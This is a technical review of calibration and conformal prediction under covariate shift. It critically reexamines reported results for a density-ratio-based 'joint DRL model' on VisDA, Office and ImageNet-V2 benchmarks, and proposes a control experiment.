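With d = 3, half of the target inputs lie above x = 3, but only about 13 of 10,000 source examples do. Any estimate of the target calibration error then depends on those few labels. In the earlier example with 160 slightly shifted coordinates, the squared distances add up to d² = 40, and the effective share is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Raising the weights to a power λ increases the share to exp(−λ²d²). With d = 3 and λ = 0.5, it rises from 0.01% to 11%. This makes the estimate more stable, but it no longer measures the error on the target, because the weighted sample now represents N(1.5,1), halfway between source and target.

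An effective sample size computed from a sample is usually too high when the target is far from the source, so a large value does not show that the weighting worked. With d = 3, the average of w² depends mostly on inputs near x = 6, which a sample of 10,000 source examples almost never contains.

It also misses target inputs that the source doesn't cover. If the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target is uniform between 0 and 2, every source example has a weight of 0.5. The effective sample size equals the full sample size, and the weighted temperature equals the ordinary one, although half of the target inputs lie outside the training data. The only sign of the problem is that the weights average 0.5 instead of 1, and normalising the weights, as is common, removes that sign. The scaled softmax, by contrast, gives uniform predictions for the uncovered inputs.

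### Sets of labels with a stated coverage

Conformal prediction replaces a single confidence with a set of categories that contains the true one with a stated probability, such as 90%, called the coverage. The usual version, split conformal prediction, computes a score for each held-out labelled example, such as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true category. It then finds a threshold that about 90% of the scores are at or below. For a new input, the set contains every category whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and the three categories have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the set contains the first two.

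The coverage holds for any classifier, however poor, as long as the new input comes from the same distribution as the held-out examples. For covariate shift, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight the scores. With n held-out source examples and a test input x, example i gets the normalised weight

p_i(x) = w(x_i) / [w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)].

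*JAWS* (2022) assigns the remaining weight, w(x) divided by the same sum, to an imaginary score of infinity. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α, where α is the permitted error rate.

This extra weight makes the prediction sets larger for inputs that are rare in the source. In the example with N(0,1) and N(1,1), w is 12 at x = 3. With 99 held-out examples, whose weights add up to about 99, the imaginary score gets 12/111 of the weight, or about 11%. Because this is more than 10%, the threshold for 90% coverage is infinite, and the set contains every category. This resembles the near-uniform predictions of the scaled softmax where R is small, but it is partly due to the sample size, since with 1,000 held-out examples the imaginary score would get only about 1% of the weight.

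The coverage on the target is at least 1 − α for any sample size if w is known, the source covers the target, and covariate shift holds. This coverage is an average over target inputs. For example, if 77% of the target photographs were clear and the rest cluttered, prediction sets with 90% coverage could contain the right category for 99% of the clear photographs and 60% of the cluttered ones.

### Coverage with estimated weights

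The guarantee fails if w is wrong. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) note in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* that the earlier method needs a ratio that is exact or well approximated. We can bound the loss of coverage if the estimated weights ŵ come from separate data and average 1 over the source. The method then guarantees coverage for a target with density ŵ(x)·p_s(x). The probability of any event under this density differs from its probability under the true target density by at most half the source average of |w(x) − ŵ(x)|. If the estimates are off by 0.2 on average, a stated coverage of 90% could therefore be as low as 80%.

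Tibshirani and colleagues point out, however, that if the shift affects only a simple variable, one can estimate the density ratio of that variable alone. For example, if a hospital starts using its two scanners in different proportions but the images from each scanner look the same as before, the exact weight for an image is its scanner's new share divided by its old share.

Even with exact weights, coverage can vary from one calibration sample to another. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) attributes this to a smaller effective sample. With an effective sample size of 31, coverage at a nominal level of 90% would typically vary by about 5 percentage points.

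In KMM-CP, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun use kernel mean matching to keep the weights below a fixed limit. They also leave out the imaginary score, so all test inputs share one threshold. They prove a bound on the coverage error with two main terms. One grows with the remaining difference between the weighted source sample and the target, and the other is proportional to 1/√n_eff. For a bound that holds with 95% probability, the second term is about 6.2/√n_eff, so keeping it below 5 percentage points requires an effective sample of about 15,500. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining the errors than for certifying a particular set.

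They tested the method on five tasks that involve predicting properties of molecules, such as toxicity. The test set was the 15% of molecules furthest from the centre of the dataset. The table shows the difference between stated and actual coverage, averaged over stated levels from 50% to 90%.

| Weights | AMES | Tox21 | BBB-Martins | hERG | HIV | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.166 | 0.409 | 0.424 | 0.034 | 0.185 | 0.244 |
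| Domain classifier | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.396 | 0.020 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| Density estimates, 8 features | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.329 | 0.031 | 0.145 | 0.140 |
| Kernel mean matching | 0.078 | 0.053 | 0.319 | 0.028 | 0.087 | 0.113 |
| Selective kernel mean matching | 0.065 | 0.015 | 0.213 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.063 |

On the HIV task, weights from a domain classifier gave worse coverage than using no weights. On BBB-Martins, no method came close to the stated coverage.

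KMM-CP's reported improvement of over 50% compares its selective version with density estimates. The selective version predicts only for the half of the test molecules that the source data can match, while the other methods predict for all of them. Without selection, kernel mean matching reduces the average error by about 19%. Abstaining may well be the right choice for the other molecules, but the improvement of over 50% combines the effects of abstaining and better weights.

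### Weights that match scores instead of inputs

A conformal threshold depends only on the distribution of the scores, so the inputs don't have to match in every respect. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) uses this to avoid estimating a density ratio. For an unlabelled photograph, we don't know which category is true, but we can compute the score of every possible category. The method uses these scores to construct two distributions that should lie on either side of the true one. The first draws each photograph's category at random with equal chances, as if the classifier were uninformative, and the second draws it from the classifier's own probabilities, as if they were correct. The method then weights the source examples to minimise an upper bound on the average coverage error, computed from these two distributions.

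Correia and Louizos used 300 labelled source examples and 300 unlabelled target images to fit the weights, and aimed for 90% coverage. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet pictures with five levels of simulated damage, and iWildCam contains animal photographs from camera traps in different places. Each cell gives the actual coverage, followed by the average number of categories in the prediction set.

| Method | iWildCam | ImageNet-C, grade 1 | Grade 3 | Grade 5 |
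|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 79.6%, 24 | 78.7%, 3 | 58.7%, 3 | 29.8%, 3 |
| Estimated density ratio | 80.3%, 26 | 84.0%, 5 | 71.7%, 13 | 48.2%, 29 |
| Optimal transport | 88.2%, 46 | 94.8%, 29 | 93.5%, 123 | 84.0%, 266 |
| Entropy scaling | 95.2%, 80 | 96.6%, 42 | 93.7%, 119 | 86.1%, 282 |
| Threshold from target labels | 90.0%, 52 | 89.8%, 11 | 89.9%, 80 | 89.7%, 339 |

The estimated ratio recovered less than a third of the missing coverage at grade 5 and almost none on iWildCam. The optimal-transport weights did much better, but at the lighter grades they produced larger sets than necessary. At grade 5, even a threshold fitted with target labels needed sets of 339 categories out of 1,000. A set that large has little practical use, although its size shows how uncertain the classifier should be.

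Entropy scaling, a simple method by Kasa and colleagues, adjusts the threshold according to how spread out the classifier's predictions are on the target. In this table, its coverage matched or exceeded that of the optimal-transport weights. But when Correia and Louizos also changed the mix of categories, entropy scaling's coverage at grade 5 fell to 31%, while the optimal-transport method's stayed at 84%.

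The optimal-transport weights lack the guarantee that exact density ratios provide. The two constructed distributions may not enclose the true one, though they did in most of the experiments. If there is little or no shift, the learned weights can make coverage worse, so Correia and Louizos advise testing for a shift first.

### Corrections that need no target sample

All of the methods so far need a sample of target inputs, which isn't available for a classifier newly installed at a hospital. Other methods therefore compare each input with the training data alone.

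Density-Softmax multiplies the logits by an estimate of the source density of the input's features. This is in effect the scaled softmax for a target spread uniformly over the features. The following table compares Density-Softmax with the scaled softmax for a source of N(0,1), a target of N(1,1) and a logit gap of 2, with the source density divided by its maximum.

| x | R(x) | Relative source density | Confidence with R(x) | Confidence with density |
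|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 33 | 0.01 | nearly 1 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 1.65 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The source density avoids the unjustified certainty at x = −3, where both distributions have little data. It also works for the first input the classifier receives. But unlike the ratio, it depends on the choice of coordinates.

Densities also vary widely when there are many features. For 160 independent standard normal features, the density at a typical source input is about exp(−80), or 2 × 10⁻³⁵, times the highest density. Multiplying by this factor would make predictions uniform even on ordinary training data. Rescaling the density would help only partly, because the densities of two ordinary source inputs can easily differ by a factor of thousands. A practical method therefore needs either few features or a function that changes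 much more slowly with the density.

Density-aware calibration uses distances instead. According to Roschewitz and colleagues, it measures how far an input is from its nearest neighbours in the training data at several layers of the network, and uses these distances to adjust the temperature for that input. It can be combined with other calibration methods. Distances avoid the extreme values that densities can take, but they still depend on the features. They also can't distinguish an unusual input that the network handles well from one that it doesn't, except as far as the labelled source examples show the difference.

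### Independent comparisons

Most of the results above come from researchers testing their own method against others, but Roschewitz and colleagues had no method to promote. They trained 420 networks for the eight tasks mentioned earlier and compared several corrections, including density-aware calibration. They did not test importance-weighted methods or scaling by R(x), so their results apply directly only to methods that need no target sample.

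Density-aware calibration considerably reduced the ECE when the mammography scanner changed, but it increased the ECE for two of the calibration methods when the stain on tissue samples changed. It made little difference on three other tasks, including chest X-rays.

Adding the texture pictures described earlier to the fitting data gave a more consistent gain. With them, ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well as energy-based calibration, which is designed for distribution shift and computes a separate temperature for each input from its logits. After accounting for the added pictures, the researchers found no significant differences between the calibration methods. Adding about a tenth as many pictures as there were held-out source examples worked well on most tasks.

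The choice of network often mattered too. Networks pre-trained on large collections of images and then fine-tuned were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction Roschewitz and colleagues applied. Ensembles, which here averaged the predictions of three networks, were also better calibrated. Fitting an ordinary temperature for each network before averaging worked best for ensembles under shift. Adding the texture pictures often made ensembles worse.

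A correction based on a density ratio should therefore have to beat a fine-tuned network or an ensemble with ordinary temperature scaling, neither of which needs target inputs. Most published tests compare it with a single network, which is easier to beat.

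## Whether the adjusted confidences match accuracy

Wang and colleagues report that the joint DRL model is better calibrated than an ordinary network and than temperature scaling. They tested it on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Categories | Shift | Network | Calibration results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office31 | 31 | Amazon, DSLR and webcam pictures | ResNet50 | charts |
| Office-Home | 65 | four visual styles | ResNet50 | charts |
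| VisDA | 12 | renderings to photographs | ResNet101 | table |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,000 | newly collected photographs | DenseNet121 | table |

The joint model was compared with a source model, which is an ordinary network trained only on source labels, and with temperature scaling. The temperature was fitted with target labels, which gave temperature scaling an advantage it wouldn't have in real use. The joint model does well in nearly all of these comparisons, but some of the figures are hard to reconcile with each other, and others are reported without the accuracies needed to interpret them.

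### Office31 and Office-Home

In the reliability diagrams for the two Office benchmarks, the joint model's curve is usually closer to the diagonal than the curves for the source model and temperature scaling. The joint model's curve mostly lies above the diagonal, so the model is underconfident. The other two are overconfident.

ECE weights overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but one may matter more to a user. An underconfident classifier sends too many cases to a human, whereas an overconfident one lets mistakes through. The joint model's underconfidence would therefore be less harmful in many applications, but a stated confidence of 60% still doesn't correspond to 60% accuracy. The constant temperature 1 + r may have caused some of this mismatch.

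The overconfidence of temperature scaling is odd, because a temperature fitted to target labels roughly balances overconfidence and underconfidence on the target. Wang and colleagues give the temperature as 1.5. This could be the starting value of the fit or its result, but the best temperature is unlikely to be the same for every benchmark. If they used 1.5 for every benchmark, the baseline was much weaker than a fitted temperature.

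The joint model also had lower Brier scores than the source model on both benchmarks, and lower scores than LL-SVI, a Bayesian method, on Office31. The Brier score combines accuracy with calibration, and accuracy rose on many of the tasks, so these scores can't show how much of the gain came from better confidences.

Another chart shows the average entropy of wrong predictions, which Wang and colleagues call misclassification entropy. It is higher for the joint model, which they interpret as failing "more gently". But any method that flattens all predictions would raise it. For example, halving logits of 2, 1 and 0 increases the entropy from 0.83 to 1.02 whether the prediction is right or wrong. A useful correction should raise the entropy of wrong predictions more than that of right ones, and checking this requires measuring both.

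### VisDA

The VisDA results are the clearest numerical evidence for the joint model, because they include both calibration error and accuracy. Wang and colleagues obtained these results without self-training.

| Method | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 9.58% | 55.04% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on target labels | 2.14% | 77.07% |
| Joint DRL model | 2.15% | 62.84% |

The table's first two rows must come from different networks, because temperature scaling can't change the predicted category and so can't raise accuracy from 55% to 77%. Perhaps the fitting step also updated the network's weights using target labels, or perhaps someone applied the temperature to a network already adapted to photographs. In either case, the table doesn't show what a fitted temperature would do for the source model or for the joint model. It therefore doesn't establish that the joint model,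 which used no target labels, can match a temperature fitted with them.

The comparison between the source model and the joint model has a different problem: the rise in accuracy could account for nearly all of the improvement in ECE, even if average confidence did not change. If the source model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, or 55.04 + 9.58 = 64.62%. The joint model's accuracy is 62.84%, so with the same average confidence it would be overconfident by only 1.78 points overall.

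Average confidence probably changed too, since the joint model tends to be underconfident. If it is underconfident in every bin, its average confidence is 60.69%, about 4 points lower than the source model's. Accuracy rose by nearly 8 points, so that would account for about two thirds of the change in the gap between confidence and accuracy.

Multiplying the logits by a positive ratio does not change the predicted category, so the gain in accuracy must come from how the network was trained. The ratio may have contributed by changing the errors that the network learns from, and class regularisation may have contributed too. Neither effect would show that the ratio identifies which photographs the network should be less confident about.

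The paper's method and temperature scaling are effectively tied on calibration on VisDA, although the method is better calibrated according to the published paper's highlights. Their results in the table differ by only 0.01. This is too small to distinguish from random error, which is about 0.2 percentage points for the accuracy alone with 55,388 photographs.

*PseudoCal* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a temperature fitted on target labels as an upper bound for all other calibration methods. This is reasonable for methods that choose a single temperature, but a correction for each input could do better, because it can lower confidence on difficult photographs without lowering it on easy ones. If the density ratio worked as intended, one would hope that the joint model would beat the fitted temperature on the same network, at least on the Brier score.

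### ImageNet-V2

For ImageNet-V2, Wang and colleagues group the images by human selection frequency, the share of annotators who accept an image's label. If eight of ten annotators agree that a picture labelled "car" shows a car, its frequency is 0.8. The ECE in each group was as follows:

| Selection frequency | Source model | Temperature scaling | Joint DRL model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 26.94% | 26.24% | 1.29% |
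| 0.2 to 0.4 | 18.18% | 17.45% | 0.36% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 13.44% | 12.81% | 0.12% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 6.67% | 6.01% | 0.19% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 3.19% | 2.46% | 0.19% |

The source model's calibration is understandably worst on the images whose labels people doubt most, so a correction that could identify those images would be useful.

Four of the joint model's five ECE values are between 0.12% and 0.36%, which seems too low. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images, and Wang and colleagues used half of them to fit the temperature, which leaves an average of 1,000 per group. If a perfectly calibrated classifier were right 70% of the time, chance alone would make its measured accuracy on 1,000 images differ from its confidence by about 1.2 points on average. Splitting the images into 15 confidence bins would make the ECE higher still. One value this low could be luck, but four are hard to explain that way. The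 table gives no accuracies, and without them the results are hard to believe or to dismiss.

An expected calibration error (ECE) this low would be normal if almost all predictions were right, or if almost all were wrong and had low confidence. With 1,000 categories, a classifier that guesses at random with uniform probabilities has a confidence of 0.1%, an accuracy of about 0.1% and an ECE near zero. There is no direct evidence that the networks were guessing like this. They started from pretrained weights, and scaling their logits would not by itself reduce their accuracy. An accurate network with near-uniform predictions would have a very high ECE, so that doesn't explain the figures either. With the accuracy in each group, readers could tell whether the result is a success, a failure or an error in the calculation.

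It is also unclear how the joint model could be calibrated in every group. Its confidence would have to fall a lot on images that people find doubtful and very little on the others, and the density ratio is supposed to distinguish the two. But with DenseNet121, the average learned ratio is between 0.686 and 0.693 in all five groups. For two categories with a logit gap of 2, changing the ratio from 0.686 to 0.693 raises the confidence by about a quarter of a percentage point. The source model's ECE differs by nearly 24 points between the first group and the last, so the average ratio can't explain why the joint model's ECE is so low in all five.

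The temperature scaling results are also strange. Temperature scaling lowers the source model's ECE by 0.6 to 0.7 points in every group. If the source model was overconfident throughout, a well-fitted temperature would have made it underconfident on some of the easier groups. The small, even improvement suggests that the temperature was too low, which fits the persistent overconfidence on the Office benchmarks.

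Finally, selection frequency mixes two kinds of uncertainty, and the ECE counts them together. Wang and colleagues say they measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant data, and leave aside aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. But if fewer than a fifth of annotators accept a label, the label may be wrong or ambiguous. A clear picture of a lorry labelled "car" would have a very low selection frequency, and more training data would not help a classifier predict that label.

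### The density ratio and human difficulty

Wang and colleagues conclude that the learned ratio is positively correlated with human selection frequency. Their main chart splits the images at a frequency of 0.2, and the higher-frequency group has a higher average ratio. The appendix gives a finer breakdown. The last column below shows the rank correlation between the ratio and the frequency, calculated from the appendix's averages. It would be 1 if the ratio rose at every step and 0 if there were no consistent trend.

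| Network | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2.583 | 3.326 | 3.315 | 3.197 | 4.089 | 0.6 |
| VGG-19 | 1.138 | 2.206 | 1.760 | 1.688 | 1.557 | 0 |
| ResNet50 | 2.060 | 2.064 | 2.072 | 2.074 | 2.072 | 0.8 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.686 | 0.693 | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.693 | 0.5 |

The best evidence for the claim is that the most doubtful images have the lowest average ratio with all four networks. If the order of the groups were random and the networks were independent, this would happen with probability 1/625. But the networks are far from independent, because they use the same images and were all pretrained on ImageNet.

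Above a frequency of 0.2, the pattern mostly disappears. With VGG-19 it reverses, and the ratio falls steadily from 2.206 to 1.557 as the labels become less doubtful. Splitting the images into two groups hides this, because the very low first value makes the rest look high. With only five groups, even the rank correlation of 0.8 for ResNet50 would not be statistically significant.

The trend for ResNet50 is also tiny. Its averages range from 2.060 to 2.074, a difference of 0.7%. If two categories had a logit gap of 1, the confidence would be 88.7% at the lower ratio and 88.8% at the higher one. The trend might still be real, since an average over many images can be very precise, but it is too small to help correct confidence.

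The range across the five groups is also small compared with the variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues used different trained models for the chart with two groups, where the averages for ResNet50 were 1.797 and 1.804. The doubtful images therefore had an average ratio of 1.80 in that chart and 2.06 in the chart with five groups, a difference about 19 times as large as the range across the five groups. The trend had the same direction both times, which is some evidence for it.

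With AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet50, the average ratio is above 1 in every group, so these values can't be true density ratios, which average at most 1 over the target. With ResNet50, a ratio of 2.07 means the domain classifier gives a typical target image a 67% probability of being from the source, and with DenseNet121, a ratio of 0.69 means a 41% probability. The domain classifiers were trained on equal numbers of source and target images, so a calibrated one would give target images an average probability of at most 50% of being from the source.

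Perhaps the domain classifiers learned very little. The learning rate for DenseNet121 was only one millionth. ImageNet-V2 was also collected to resemble ImageNet, so the exact ratio may well be close to 1 for most images. If so, a nearly constant output would be about right apart from its scale, and ImageNet-V2 would be a poor test of whether the ratio tracks difficulty, because it has hardly any covariate shift to detect.

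VisDA is a better test in this respect. Wang and colleagues show plausible examples from several categories, in which cluttered or partly hidden objects receive lower ratios than clear ones. They also report that self-training with the joint model improves accuracy most on photographs with low ratios, by about 6% on hard examples. This suggests that the ratio partly reflects how difficult a VisDA photograph is. It is weak evidence about calibration, because any method that improves accuracy has more room to do so on difficult photographs.

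### Pseudo-labels

The remaining evidence comes from pseudo-labels, which are a classifier's own predictions on unlabelled images, treated as true labels. Training on wrong pseudo-labels reinforces the classifier's mistakes, so training should use only predictions that are likely to be right. If the joint model's confidences help choose better pseudo-labels, accuracy on the target should rise.

In self-training, Wang and colleagues added the most confident predictions to the training set after each pass through the data. They started with 6.5% of predictions and raised that share by 0.85 points per pass, up to 16.5%. They compared their version with CBST, which balances the categories when it selects pseudo-labels, and with CRST, which also smooths the confidences. ASG starts from a network that retains more of what it learned on real photographs. The table gives accuracy on VisDA, averaged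 over the twelve categories.

| Self-training method | Ordinary start | ASG start |
|---|---|---|
| CBST | 76.4% | 82.23% |
| CRST | 78.1% | 84.21% |
| Joint DRL model | 83.75% | 85.25% |

The joint model beat CRST by more than 5 points with the ordinary start and by about 1 point with the better start. It did better in eight categories and worse in four. For example, accuracy on trains rose from 74.88% to 81.75%, while accuracy on cars fell from 84.40% to 77.18%.

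This gain does not depend much on calibration, because self-training uses confidence mainly to rank images. If a classifier halved its confidence on every image, its calibration could become much worse, but it would still rank the images the same way and choose the same pseudo-labels. Wang and colleagues also report better calibration after self-training, but they measure it with the Brier score, which would improve with accuracy anyway.

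FixMatch, the other method they tested, does use the level of confidence. It makes two copies of each unlabelled image, one slightly altered (flipped or shifted) and one heavily distorted. If the classifier's confidence on the slightly altered copy exceeds a threshold, FixMatch uses the predicted category as the label for the distorted copy. Wang and colleagues replaced FixMatch's ordinary softmax with the joint model's predictions. They took labelled images from one dataset and unlabelled images from another. One pair of datasets was CIFAR-10 and STL10, which contain photographs and have nine categories in common. The other was MNIST and SVHN, which contain handwritten digits and house numbers. Their appendix adds results with fewer labels.

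| Source → target | Source labels | FixMatch, source | Joint, source | FixMatch, target | Joint, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL10 | 4,000 | 91.60% | 95.17% | 59.61% | 69.38% |
| | 250 | 65.70% | 93.58% | 47.92% | 66.01% |
| | 40 | 50.98% | 92.50% | 23.50% | 63.69% |
| MNIST → SVHN | 40,000 | 99.43% | 99.46% | 26.50% | 30.96% |
| | 400 | 99.25% | 99.29% | 25.62% | 32.19% |
| | 40 | 97.26% | 97.28% | 25.84% | 27.06% |

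The gains on STL10 are nearly 10 points with 4,000 labels and 40 points with 40 labels. On SVHN, they range from about 1 to 7 points, and accuracy remains low for a task where random guessing is right 10% of the time.

With only 40 labels, accuracy on the source dataset, CIFAR-10, rose from 51% to 92.5%. A method for handling unfamiliar target images would not normally improve accuracy on familiar ones this much. A likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues started from models already trained with FixMatch. They tried two kinds, one trained using unlabelled source images and the other using unlabelled target images. Starting from the first kind gave about 5% higher final performance in the test with CIFAR-10 and STL10. If the published figures use this better start and the FixMatch baseline does not, the joint model benefited from many unlabelled CIFAR-10 images that the baseline never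 saw. The better start alone could then account for about half of the gain on STL10 with 4,000 labels.

Even in a fair comparison, an improvement could come simply from a more cautious classifier, which passes fewer pseudo-labels over the threshold. With two categories and a threshold of 95%, multiplying every logit by 0.7 selects the same pseudo-labels as raising the threshold to 98.5%. To credit the density ratio, one would have to show that FixMatch with a stricter threshold does not perform as well.

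Methods that adapt a network to a target domain can raise accuracy while making calibration worse. Pampari and Ermon found that domain-adapted networks are miscalibrated under covariate shift, and concluded that such methods focus on accuracy rather than calibration. In the tests of TransCal on Office-Home, calibration error also rose along with accuracy. Training on pseudo-labels could plausibly have this effect, because it makes the network more confident in its existing predictions.

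### Label shift in VisDA

The joint model assumes covariate shift, but VisDA also has label shift, because the number of renderings per photograph varies from 1.42 to 4.23 across categories. Wang and colleagues reply that their model still works on VisDA and is effective against covariate shift whether or not other shifts are present.

The first half of this reply is fair with regard to accuracy. A method can be useful when its assumptions are only roughly true, and few real datasets would satisfy them exactly. But the accuracies in the self-training table are averaged over categories, with each category weighted equally however common it is in the target, so they are a weak test of whether label shift does any harm.

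Confidence is more sensitive to label shift. Suppose an image could belong to either A, the category with 4.23 renderings per photograph, or B, the one with 1.42. Suppose also that renderings and photographs look the same within each category, so that label shift is the only shift. If 90% of such images are A in the source, the odds of A are 9 to 1. In the target, A is less common relative to B, and the odds fall to 9 × 1.42/4.23, or about 3 to 1. The correct confidence falls from 90% to 75%.

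The density ratio moves the confidence the other way. VisDA has 2.75 renderings per photograph overall, so A is 1.54 times as common in the source as in the target, and B is 0.52 times as common. The image therefore has a ratio of 1.28, and multiplying the logits by it raises the confidence from 90% to 94%. For an image that is 90% likely to be B in the source, the correct confidence on the target is 96%, but the ratio of 0.55 lowers it to 77%.

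| Image | Source confidence | Correct on the target | After scaling by R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably A | 90% | 75% | 94% |
| Probably B | 90% | 96% | 77% |

These are the largest errors that the VisDA proportions could cause between two categories at this confidence, and training may compensate for some of them. The ratio between renderings and photographs also reflects much larger differences in appearance, which may outweigh the effect of the proportions. But the example shows that label shift can make the correction move confidence in the wrong direction for a whole category without changing the ranking within each category or the average accuracy. Good results on VisDA therefore don't establish that the adjusted confidences match accuracy.

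VisDA makes this easy to test because its photographs have labels. One could discard renderings until every category had the same ratio of renderings to photographs, retrain the model, and see whether its calibration improves. Wang and colleagues list the study of other shifts as future work and describe its absence as a limitation.

### Later comparisons

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated these calibration results or directly compared the joint model with a later method. The code is public, so lack of access is unlikely to be the reason.

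Several later papers could have tested the joint model. Hu and colleagues tested calibration on Office31, Office-Home and VisDA, among other benchmarks, with ten methods of adapting a network. Their own method, PseudoCal, blends pairs of target images, labels each blend with the predicted category of the dominant image, and fits a temperature to the results. Their overview of calibration methods for adapted networks includes TransCal and the method of Park and colleagues, both based on importance weights, but not the joint model.

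*Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy* (2024) compares a similar set of methods and also leaves it out. It does test TransCal, whose developers had reported ECEs of 16.1% and 7.8% on VisDA with two adapted networks. In the 2024 tests, TransCal's average calibration error over three networks was 38.7%. The networks and binning methods may differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to warrant caution about any method that only its developers have tested.

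*Density-Softmax* (Bui and Liu, 2023) is the closest to a successor, and Anqi Liu also co-wrote the papers on the 2014 classifier and the joint model. The method also rests on a worst-case argument, but it scales the logits by the source density instead of the ratio. Bui and Liu compare it mainly with ensembles and other methods that work without target data, so their results don't show what is lost by dropping the target density. Kim and colleagues (2026) return to worst-case learning for a known target but report only accuracy.

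### An experiment that would decide the matter

The main uncertainty is whether the learned ratio identifies the inputs on which the classifier is overconfident, or whether the benefit comes from higher accuracy and a general softening of the predictions. One can separate these explanations by training the joint model once on VisDA, keeping its logits fixed, and changing only the factor that multiplies them:

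1. Use the learned ratio of each photograph, as in the published model.
2. Use one constant for all photographs, chosen so that the average confidence is the same as in step 1. This requires no labels.
3. Shuffle the learned ratios, so that each photograph gets the ratio of another one picked at random.
4. Use one constant fitted to the labels of half the photographs.

Every factor is positive, so the predicted categories and the accuracy are the same in all four cases. Any difference in calibration must come from the confidences. Only the half of the photographs not used in step 4 should count towards the results.

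The most informative control is shuffling the ratios, which keeps the same range of values but breaks the link between each ratio and its photograph. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard half of the photographs, correct confidences gave a mean squared error of 0.15, and a single confidence gave 0.24. Shuffling the correct confidences would give 0.33. If the learned ratios contain useful information, shuffling them should raise the error similarly. If shuffling makes no difference, the ratios only soften the predictions, which a simpler method could also do.

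The results should include accuracy, the Brier score, and average confidence minus accuracy in five groups of photographs, from the lowest ratios to the highest. With a constant factor, the classifier should be most overconfident in the group with the lowest ratios. The learned ratio should remove most of that error. If the learned ratio and the constant factor give about the same error in each group, the ratio isn't improving the confidences, even if the overall ECE is low.

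VisDA is large enough for this test. On half of its photographs, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 0.7% by chance with 15 bins, so differences of 2 or 3 points between the four versions would be easy to see. Several training runs would still be necessary because the learned ratios vary so much from one run to another. The same test on Office31 should include the two shifts to Amazon pictures, where the 2024 comparison found uncorrected calibration errors of about 29% with one adapted network. The same network's errors between DSLR and webcam pictures were only about 1%, which leaves little to correct.
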